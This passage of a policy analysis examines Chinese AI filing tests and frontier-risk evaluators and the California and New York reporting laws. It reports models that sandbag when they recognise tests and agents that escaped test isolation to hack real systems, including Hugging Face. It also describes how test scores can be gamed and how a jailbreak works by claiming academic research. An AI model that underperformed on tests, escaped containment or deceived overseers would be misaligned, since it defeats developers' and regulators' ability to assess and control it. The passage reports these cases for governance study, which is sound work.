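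In November 2026 the CAC still cited the 2023 measures as its authority for filings. It has also proposed revising its wider rules for online services, and the second public consultation closed on 2 August. According to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), the draft has a new section on services that use AI, which would strengthen the response to larger AI safety risks. Article 10 of the draft, in the CAC's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026), would require online services to meet mandatory national standards. It would not make the standard that companies use for their filing tests binding, because that standard is only recommended.

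### What the standard tests

That standard is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It was developed from TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document available in English as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. TC260 is the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards.

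The standard lists 31 risks in five categories:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or spreading pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, including breaches of intellectual property rights
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation, invasion of privacy and harm to health
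- two kinds of failure in sensitive services such as medical advice, where an answer is badly wrong or of no use

None of the 31 mentions biological weapons, hacking or loss of control over a model. An official could classify instructions for a weapon as "other content prohibited by laws", but the standard doesn't require anyone to test for them.

The company builds three banks of test questions and has to update them at least once a month. The main bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, and at least 20 on each of the others. Of the other two banks, one contains questions the model should refuse and the other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups and national heroes. A company therefore can't pass by making its model refuse everything that sounds political.

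| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, checked by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Acceptable answers, checked by software | The same 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

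The standard presents these test methods as reference material, although its requirements also include the 90% pass mark. Companies often prepare far more than the minimum. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that the CAC required 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test for safe answers, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline (quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*). It is unclear whether the CAC has kept asking for so many since the final standard took effect.

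The tests don't include red-teaming. Bit Wise explained in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that, under the 2024 draft, a model could pass by refusing a forbidden question, even if it would answer when the user claimed to be doing academic research. The final standard does require companies to monitor for malicious inputs, including adversarial attacks, but an assessor checks this by reading policies and logs instead of attacking the model. Other safeguards may stop such an attack in practice, since Chinese services often close a chat after a refusal, for example.

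### What 1,000 answers can show

Suppose an assessor samples 1,000 answers and finds 100 unacceptable. The model scores exactly 90% and passes.

This pass mark is stricter than it sounds, because the standard applies it to the model's raw output, before keyword lists and other filters are applied. The sample is also large enough to measure an ordinary failure rate well. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* answers is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or 0.95 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 2 points either way. A model that gives acceptable answers to 88% of the questions in the long run would pass only about 3% of the time, while a model at 92% would pass about 99% of the time.

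Those figures are for one honest test, but the company does its own testing. If it took ten separate samples and reported the best, the 88% model would have roughly a one in four chance of passing. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it. If a company trains on the same questions it uses for the final test, the score will overstate how well the model handles new ones. Officials can catch both problems by asking their own questions, which is a good reason for the provincial tests.

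A bigger weakness is that the 90% figure combines very different failures. In a bank of 2,000 questions, 50 might concern the promotion of terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them, and the model could fail all 25 and still score 97.5% if it passed everything else. The refusal test might not catch this either. Its bank of 500 questions must include only 20 on each risk, so about 12 would appear in a sample of 300, and the pass mark allows 15 failures.

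The test is even weaker at catching rare but severe failures. If a model gives usable instructions for a weapon once in every 10,000 questions of the kind in the bank, there is about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) that a sample of 1,000 contains no such answer. If one did turn up, it would count as one of the 100 permitted failures, the same as a mildly discriminatory remark.

Rare failures matter because so many people use these services. Beijing's leading models handle 746 million calls a day, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). An answer that occurs once in a million calls would occur about 746 times a day, but a test of 1,000 answers would have a 0.1% chance of finding it.

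A larger test would help with some of this. By the rule of three, 30,000 answers without a severe failure would put the 95% upper bound on the rate of such failures at one in 10,000, and some companies apparently have enough questions for that. But the bound would apply only to questions like those in the bank, and an attacker with a universal jailbreak asks different ones.

These questions would not measure a model's dangerous abilities, however many were asked. A refusal contains none of the 31 risks, so a model that knows how to make a pathogen more dangerous but declines to explain gets the same mark as a model that doesn't know. Hacking ability is even harder to detect this way. A reviewer could have read thousands of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers to ordinary questions without learning that it could break into the Zero Energy network.

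### Who does the technical work

Companies do most of the testing. Under the standard, a company can run the tests itself or hire an outside firm of its choice, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost no company had hired one. Bit Wise also cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argued that companies could use forbidden training data and conceal it. Provincial officials can check a model's answers through their test accounts, but the documents on Guangzhou's list give them only the company's description of its training data.

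The role of the provincial offices is less clear. According to Guangzhou's guide, the provincial office runs technical tests. Some of Bit Wise's sources agreed that provinces ran tests, while others said that provinces only forwarded documents to the national CAC. Bit Wise suggested that practice might differ by province. Requirements may differ too. NetEase, a Chinese technology company, reported that provincial offices often demanded higher scores than the standard, and advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97%. NetEase sells compliance services, so it has a reason to make the requirements sound demanding, but the Wall Street Journal's figures also suggest that meeting the minimum was often not enough.

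Officials' experience with filed models is uneven. Beijing had more than 200 in January 2026, or 30% of the national total, while the other 30 provincial-level regions averaged fewer than 20 each. An official in Beijing may see several models a month, while one in a small province may go months without seeing any.

The national CAC also tests models. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the CAC had forced ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI to take part in a review, as quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. According to *Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024), the models had to answer questions on sensitive political topics and President Xi Jinping. When Bit Wise investigated, the authorities had published nothing about what their tests covered, but all the insiders in its investigation expected content to be the main concern.

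Lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced tests to other organisations, but Bit Wise could not find out which. These organisations could supply skills that the CAC lacks. But without their names, outsiders can't tell whether they have expertise beyond content moderation, or whether they also sell services to the companies whose models they test.

The CAC can draw on two expert bodies that it oversees, TC260 and CNCERT (the national computer emergency response centre) (Sheehan and Singer, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025). TC260 produced the test standard with drafting help from CNCERT, leading universities, a police research institute and companies including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, whose own models have to pass the test. This shows that the CAC can call on some of the country's best AI engineers when it writes rules, but not that they help review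 filings or that CNCERT tests individual models.

Neither the CAC's November notice nor Guangzhou's guide gives the number of reviewers, their qualifications or the time they spend on each filing. The total number of filings, which gives some idea of the workload, rose from 302 at the end of 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*) to 748 a year later (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). In September and October 2026, the CAC accepted 133 filings, or about three per working day.

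The CAC can review so many services because its kind of test takes little staff time. Suppose officials repeated the standard's manual tests on each of those 133 services, reading 1,000 answers from the main bank and 300 from each of the others, or 1,600 in total. At one minute per answer, that is about 27 hours per service and 3,550 hours for all of them, which 11 full-time readers could manage in two months. Several rounds of testing at both provincial and national level might multiply that by five or more, but a large regulator could still do it. By contrast, the independent retesting assumed for the EU's Model Reports takes 40 person-weeks per model. At that rate, 133 services would occupy more than 600 people for the same two months.

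Even so, the CAC was struggling to keep up in 2024, according to one of the lawyers. It was considering requiring the full procedure only for high-risk models. That August its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process and reduce companies' costs.

Political pressure for speed has continued. Some officials worry that too much regulation would hold back Chinese AI, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025). Beijing has cut its average filing time to two months by giving companies one-on-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Such guidance can help companies fix real problems sooner, but the city also boasts of having the most filed models in the country, which gives its officials a reason to help more models pass.

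### Long practice in a narrow subject

China arguably has more practice in testing AI before launch than any other state. UK AISI and CAISI concentrate on a small number of frontier models, and the EU's AI Office is new to enforcement. The CAC has accepted more than 1,200 services and sent an unknown number back for changes. Many of those services are far from the frontier, and the latest batch includes three that run on phones, so the total is a better measure of administrative experience than of technical difficulty.

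That experience is still useful. The CAC already has a form that companies must fill in, a routine for getting test accounts and a way to make a company fix its model before launch. It can also suspend a service that later breaks the rules. Bit Wise suggested that such a system might become a formidable tool for governing frontier risks. If the Chinese government decided to require tests for biological or hacking risks, it could add them to the existing procedure, whereas the US government would first have to require companies to submit their models.

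The other reading is that this practice concerns political and social content and would help little with frontier risks. The standard's history supports this reading. TC260-003 told developers to pay attention to long-term dangers such as models that deceive people, copy themselves, write malicious software or help make biological and chemical weapons. It included no tests for these dangers, and the draft of the national standard then dropped the passage. Sheehan and Singer found in 2025 that control of political content had been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and that China lagged behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks.

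The second reading is more convincing with regard to skill. Someone who has judged thousands of answers about Chinese history has learned to apply a written rule consistently, but it takes a virologist to judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a virus, and someone who has built cyberattack tests to judge whether a failed attack reflects a weak model or a weak test. The CAC would also need to request more than it does now, including helpful-only versions of models and full transcripts of long tasks.

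Some skills would carry over, because content reviewers learn how users disguise forbidden requests, and the same tricks can get dangerous technical help out of a model. The CAC's computer security specialists at CNCERT might adapt even more easily. China also has organisations outside the CAC that test for dangerous abilities, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry. But a company can complete all six steps in Guangzhou's guide without any of these organisations testing its model.

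## China and frontier risks: several evaluators and no responsible authority

CAICT and a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai are among the Chinese institutions that test for dangers the filing system does not cover, but none of them has clear authority over developers. No ministry is responsible for judging frontier risks.

### What developers have to report

Zhang Linghan directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. In an interview with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, she discussed how China regulates frontier AI without regular red-teaming. The rules depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government", according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeff Ding's Chinese AI newsletter, ChinAI.

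Such a system can miss a danger even if every researcher is honest, because a developer can report only what it has found. President Biden's 2023 order did not require testing either, but it named four dangers and set a computing threshold, so a company at least knew when it had to report and on what.

The science ministry handles most of the ethical oversight. Its 2023 guidelines require certain organisations to set up ethics review committees, according to an interview published by the Swedish think tank ISDP (2026). Newer interim measures deal specifically with AI research. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes a translation, argues that they allow companies to obtain ethics review from outside providers. A good committee might stop a reckless experiment, but it needs technical testers to establish whether a model has a dangerous ability.

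China also revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. A new Article 20 commits the government to improving AI ethics guidelines and strengthening risk monitoring and evaluation, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI. These commitments don't specify which results developers should send or to whom.

The CAC and other agencies came closer to imposing a specific duty in May 2026, when they issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks. A developer could follow them by improving its monitoring without measuring how well its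 model can hack.

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the fullest official account of frontier risks. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, writes it under the CAC's guidance. The first version, in 2024, acknowledged that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, in September 2025, added a principle of preventing loss of control and a system for grading risks. It also covered the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

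Version 3.0 replaced it in September 2026. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that recognise a test and deliberately do worse, and others that break out of a test environment and hack real systems to raise their scores. The committee concludes that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety testing itself, which shows that it understands why a reassuring score may prove little.

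But the framework is guidance. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at Zhang's university, described it on state television as a yardstick regulators can use when supervising companies (央视新闻, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). It could still influence companies, because one that needs the CAC's approval for its next chatbot has good reason to follow the CAC's advice.

Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical support centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing of safeguards, contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, according to 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. That design is sensible for a government with few frontier testers, but regulators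 would still need some for the spot checks.

A binding law may follow. On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, announced that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle. Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, said that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative, according to *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) on the news site 凤凰网. He also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try new products under supervision, to ease the burden on business. The announcement did not specify which test results developers would have to disclose or which agency would assess them.

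For now, Zhang's description is still accurate. The government expects developers to report serious dangers promptly, but has not required them to look for those dangers in any particular way.

### CAICT and the industry ministry's tests

CAICT launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part. Ding compared three Chinese safety evaluations in 2025 and found that CAICT updated its evaluation most regularly.

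CAICT's most revealing published tests covered 15 open-source coding models in July 2025, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". According to AI Safety in China, non-experts who asked for attack code in plain language got a working program in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of the more advanced prompt attacks.

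How alarming this is depends on whether the 9.5% is a share of all outputs or only of the working programs. In the first case, a novice who tried 20 times would have an 86% chance of getting at least one ready-to-use program, assuming independent attempts. In the second, the rate per attempt is 3.1% and the chance is 47%. Either way, the result is serious, and the CAC's filing tests would probably miss it.

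Other CAICT findings are harder to use. CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output had risen by 200% under attack, which could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. It did not name the model, and Ding found that it had anonymised most of its results. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it prevents customers and outside researchers from acting on the findings. CAICT may give the names to the industry ministry privately.

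In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. The round had five broad categories, including the safety of coding models and of AI smartphones. A company that expected a bad result could choose not to register, although CAICT can test any model whose weights the developer has published.

CAICT has also explained why it does not concentrate on the most extreme risks. In a November 2025 report, it ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because the harm, though very severe, seemed unlikely in the near term, but it recommended long-term monitoring. The report did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear risks, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance. CAICT observed that foreign evaluations tend to focus on frontier risks and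 malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with the country's laws, policies and values.

CAICT's ranking was defensible at the time but is hard to defend now. Eight months later, two OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the restrictions of a UK AISI test environment, as The Straits Times reported.

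The industry ministry started a second project in July 2026, when its National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark. The centre considered existing frameworks inadequate. The South China Morning Post reported that the benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will combine automated stress tests with human oversight and include jailbreaks, which is an improvement on the filing tests.

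But the benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the CAC's content standard. The two lists are probably identical or very similar, and if so, the new benchmark would test for the same problems more thoroughly. None of its six announced dimensions covers biological weapons or a model's ability to hack. The companies that help build the benchmark bring useful expertise, but they may also have to take it, which would give them a reason to prefer tests they can pass.

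### Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that also develops its own models, comes closest to doing the kind of frontier testing that UK AISI does. It published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks.

The laboratory then applied the framework to leading models and found, in its first technical report, that none had crossed a red line. It could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. An updated edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on hacking, manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. These risks are close to those Western evaluators study and have little in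 common with those on the CAC's list.

Researchers from the laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also built PACEbench, a test of hacking ability with several machines, uncertain targets and real defences. The seven frontier models they tested managed some simple tasks with a single flaw, did much worse on networks of several machines, and never got past defences such as web application firewalls. The researchers concluded in 2025 that current models were not yet a significant threat in real-world hacking. About a year later, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into UK AISI's hardened network in every run. The researchers' conclusion may have been right for the models they tested, but a government would have to repeat such tests every few months to rely on them.

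Concordia AI tries to do this with its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. A second version came out in July 2026, and AI Safety in China reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia is a private organisation, so it can warn officials but cannot make them or a developer respond.

ChinAI and Concordia AI report test results from CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory but give no figures for testing staff or budgets. Without these figures, one can't estimate how many models the two institutions could study in a year, though one can for the EU's safety unit. The institutions' published work shows that China has people who can design serious tests, but not whether it has enough of them.

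### A safety institute that does not test

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its founding members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI, according to AI Safety in China. Its senior backers include the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan.

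In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) called the institute's creation a pivotal moment for China's frontier AI governance but expected it to face substantial challenges at home. The institute is a network of existing institutions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that it does not evaluate models itself. Several of its members do evaluate models, but each has its own methods, funders and supervisors.

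CnAISDA does bring those members together. In July 2026, for example, it organised a closed-door discussion in Shanghai on evaluation, standards and the protection of critical infrastructure (Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026)). Such meetings could help the testers agree on methods, but they would not give anyone the right to see an unreleased model.

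### Company promises and open weights

Chinese companies have voluntarily promised more than the law requires. Zhipu signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments through the industry alliance that works with CAICT. They promised to red-team their models, set up safety teams and be more open about what their models can do. A revised version in July 2025 put more emphasis on frontier risks.

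The promises show that leading companies accept red-teaming as normal practice, but they do not give officials a right to see the results or set a penalty for a company that tests badly. Signing also does not seem to guarantee strong safeguards. More than two years after Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, CAISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of the company's GLM-5.2.

CAISI could make that assessment because Z.ai had published the model's weights. Many leading Chinese models are open, which makes them much easier to check. CAICT needed no company's permission to test its 15 coding models, and testers can retrain an open model to see what it does without its refusals. UK AISI and the EU's AI Office have to ask developers for that kind of access to a closed model. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July break-in by OpenAI's models because more tightly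 restricted American models were less useful.

Stopping a dangerous open model is much harder. The CAC can suspend a chatbot that runs on a company's servers, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. TC260 acknowledges in its 2026 framework that users may remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer can't repair every copy. If a test reveals a serious danger a week after release, it is therefore too late to do much more than warn people. The developer of a closed model could still add a filter or withdraw the model.

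A regulator that wanted to control open models would therefore have to test them before release. Developers could help by releasing them in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, according to AI Safety in China. A staged release gives testers time to find problems while the developer still has some control, but this helps only if someone uses that time to test and the developer is willing to stop the release.

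### Why nobody is clearly in charge

China has plenty of agencies with power over some part of AI.

| Body | Main responsibility | What it could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Online content, algorithms and data | Power to block or suspend a public service |
| Industry ministry | Industrial policy and technical standards | CAICT's testers and the new benchmark |
| Science ministry | Research policy, funding and ethics | Influence over research before there is a product |
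| NDRC | Economic planning and infrastructure | Coordination between ministries |
| Ministry of Public Security | Cybercrime and network security | Police powers and technical institutes |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence and state security | Knowledge of foreign threats |
| Armed forces | Military uses of AI | Expertise in cyber operations |

Asia Society concludes that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". It describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who understand model testing have little power and the agencies with power can't evaluate a frontier model. It finds a similar gap in Washington, where CAISI's testers had little influence on the Mythos and Fable decision.

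The analysis is persuasive, though it may make the CAC look weaker than it is. The CAC already decides whether public AI services can launch. Cai Qi, President Xi Jinping's chief of staff, has a senior position in the party commission above it, and Asia Society expects the CAC's warnings about AI to reach the leadership quickly. But the CAC lacks a mandate to judge frontier risks and enough people who can do it. Its head is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, which helps explain why it has put content first.

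Each of the other candidates has a drawback. The industry ministry has testers, but it also promotes the industry they test. The NDRC can coordinate ministries but is mainly an economic planner. The security services know a great deal about hacking. In September 2026 the State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. But there is little public evidence that the security services test Chinese models before release, and a spy agency that found a dangerous hacking ability in a model might want to use it.

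Many of these bodies meet in TC260's working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to AI Safety in China, his deputies come from CAICT, CNCERT, a Ministry of Public Security research institute and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou urged members to anticipate frontier risks and to explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. These people would be an excellent starting point for a joint evaluation team, but the group writes standards and has no role in approving models.

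Some Chinese scholars want the law to specify who can act in an emergency. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed giving the State Council, China's cabinet, explicit power to suspend the development or use of an AI technology that poses an extreme risk, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. The State Council would make the final decision, but it would still need a competent body to tell it when the conditions had been met. Zhou also acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagreed on whether the country needed a comprehensive AI law.

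### How fast China could build capacity

The case for optimism about China's capacity to evaluate red-teaming results starts with its researchers. Chinese AI safety research grew from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026, according to figures from Concordia AI in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, estimated that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month. Chinese researchers have studied self-replication and models that behave differently under evaluation, two of the subjects that matter most for judging red-team results.

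The second advantage is the filing system, because the CAC could add a frontier test to it. This might not require many testers. If seven of the 133 services the CAC accepted in September and October 2026 were close enough to the frontier to each need the 40 person-weeks of independent testing assumed for the EU's reports, the total would be 280 person-weeks. About 32 full-time testers could do that in two months. Britain hired three times as many technical staff in about three years, and China has a far larger pool of engineers.

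Political attention is also growing. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. On 16 November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflict with human expectations and might threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The essay did not call for slower development, and some readers took it as the journal's view rather than a change in policy. It matters mainly because officials who want money or authority for frontier testing can now quote it.

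The pessimistic case is that skilled people and legal powers do not make a working evaluator while they are in different institutions. Asia Society found no sign that Chinese technical bodies had developed relationships with cybersecurity and biosecurity experts like those CAISI has, or channels for testing models under classified conditions. It also thought that Chinese testers worked less closely with developers than CAISI's did. Those relationships take time to build, and researchers can write a paper on a public model without them. Combining the institutions would also give one ministry power at the expense of others, which usually takes longer than hiring.

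Commercial pressure is also an obstacle to frontier testing. The NDRC's sandboxes and Beijing's faster filings are meant to help companies launch products. A month of testing would be a heavy burden on a developer trying to catch up with American rivals, especially if it could avoid the delay by publishing its weights abroad.

China could build a credible hacking evaluation fairly quickly, because CAICT, CNCERT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the security ministries all have relevant skills. Biology would probably take longer, since it needs specialists and in some cases a laboratory, and CAICT's 2025 report did not cover it. As a first step, the State Council could, at very little cost, name one body to receive frontier test results and require the others to help it. Until that happens, new benchmarks will add evidence that no one is responsible for acting on.

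### Talks with the United States

China's lack of a clear evaluator also limits the agreements it can make with other countries. At their September 2026 summit, Presidents Xi and Trump agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Neither side agreed to slow development. After the two met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they would do "some joint guardrails", but China's record of the meeting gave little detail.

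Asia Society argues that such talks need technical counterparts on both sides. An earlier dialogue, held in Geneva in May 2024, relied on diplomats and national security staff and did not continue under the next American president. For the new talks, the obvious counterpart to CAISI, a government agency that tests models, is CnAISDA, but CnAISDA is a network that does no testing. If American officials reported that a Chinese model had escaped from a test, it is unclear who in Beijing would examine the evidence and have the authority to order a response.

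Access would be a problem even for well-matched testers. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a system's safety without access, but officials in Washington may interpret this as a request for American technology. CAISI can download a Chinese open model, while Chinese evaluators have no comparable way to study an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The two sides might therefore find it easier to compare test methods or exchange warnings about risks both recognise than to inspect each other's best models.

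Some agreements on AI don't require governments to test models. In late 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Asia Society regards as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries before the new talks. A limit on models that can hack hardened networks, however, would require both governments to decide which models have that ability and to have some reason to believe each other's answer.

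## California and New York: reports sent to general-purpose agencies

California and New York have each designated by law an agency to receive developers' risk reports, but both agencies have other main jobs. California chose its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and New York chose its financial regulator. Neither law lets officials test a model or stop its release.

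### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's order. It places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law concerns catastrophic risks, defined as those where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute to the incident by helping make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping control.

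A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, reduces risks, protects unreleased models from theft and uses outside evaluators. By the time it releases a new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve this purpose. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

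SB 53 does not specify how good the tests must be. A California State Assembly committee analysis noted that it sets no particular standards and only makes developers explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* overstates the duty by listing independent assessments as a required part of a framework. The law requires companies to describe their approach to using third parties, and a company could presumably answer that it uses them very little.

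Large developers also send Cal OES confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Companies often run their most advanced models internally before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). For example, most of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were copies of an unreleased research model. OpenAI had switched off their cyber safeguards for a test and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet.

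Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
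- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The Hugging Face hack may not meet this definition. It apparently injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, which leaves only the last category. The test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. But lawyers could dispute whether agents that find an unplanned way out have deceived anyone. If they have not, a quarterly summary would be the state's only required notice of such an event. Even the summary might not be required, because SB 53 does not define internal use, and a company might say that testing a model is not using it.

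### How New York's law differs

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The laws differ in ways that matter for technical review in their confidential reports and in the powers of the agency that receives them, as set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

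| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident has occurred |
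| Sharing of summaries with other agencies | Not mentioned | Allowed |
| Power to add reporting rules | None | Yes, where they would help safety and transparency |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Funding for the work | No appropriation in the law | Fees on large developers |

New York's rule-making power could matter most. If its office found that summaries left out the number of attempts or the model version, it could write a rule requiring both, whereas California's legislature would have to change the law. New York also requires large developers to register and name a person who will answer officials' questions, so officials know whom to ask when they don't understand a summary.

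The 72-hour deadline can make first reports less informative, because a developer may still know little about why its model misbehaved. The first report only has to include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether internal use was involved. Developers may amend their reports but do not have to. New York's office can consider requiring more information after an incident, but it would need staff who know what to request.

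### Who receives the reports

California's reporting portal belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of Cal OES. The center is a sensible place to send reports about stolen models or hacking, but less so for reports about a model that can help make a virus. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page that leads to the portal, lists no reviewers, budget or method for assessing reports, so it is unclear whether anyone at the agency can judge an AI evaluation. SB 53 provided no dedicated funding, but Cal OES could have used its existing budget.

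The law also provides for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster with expert staff that might one day give California the equipment to run its own tests. But even the planning depends on a separate appropriation, and the law describes CalCompute as a resource for research and innovation, not for checking developers' reports.

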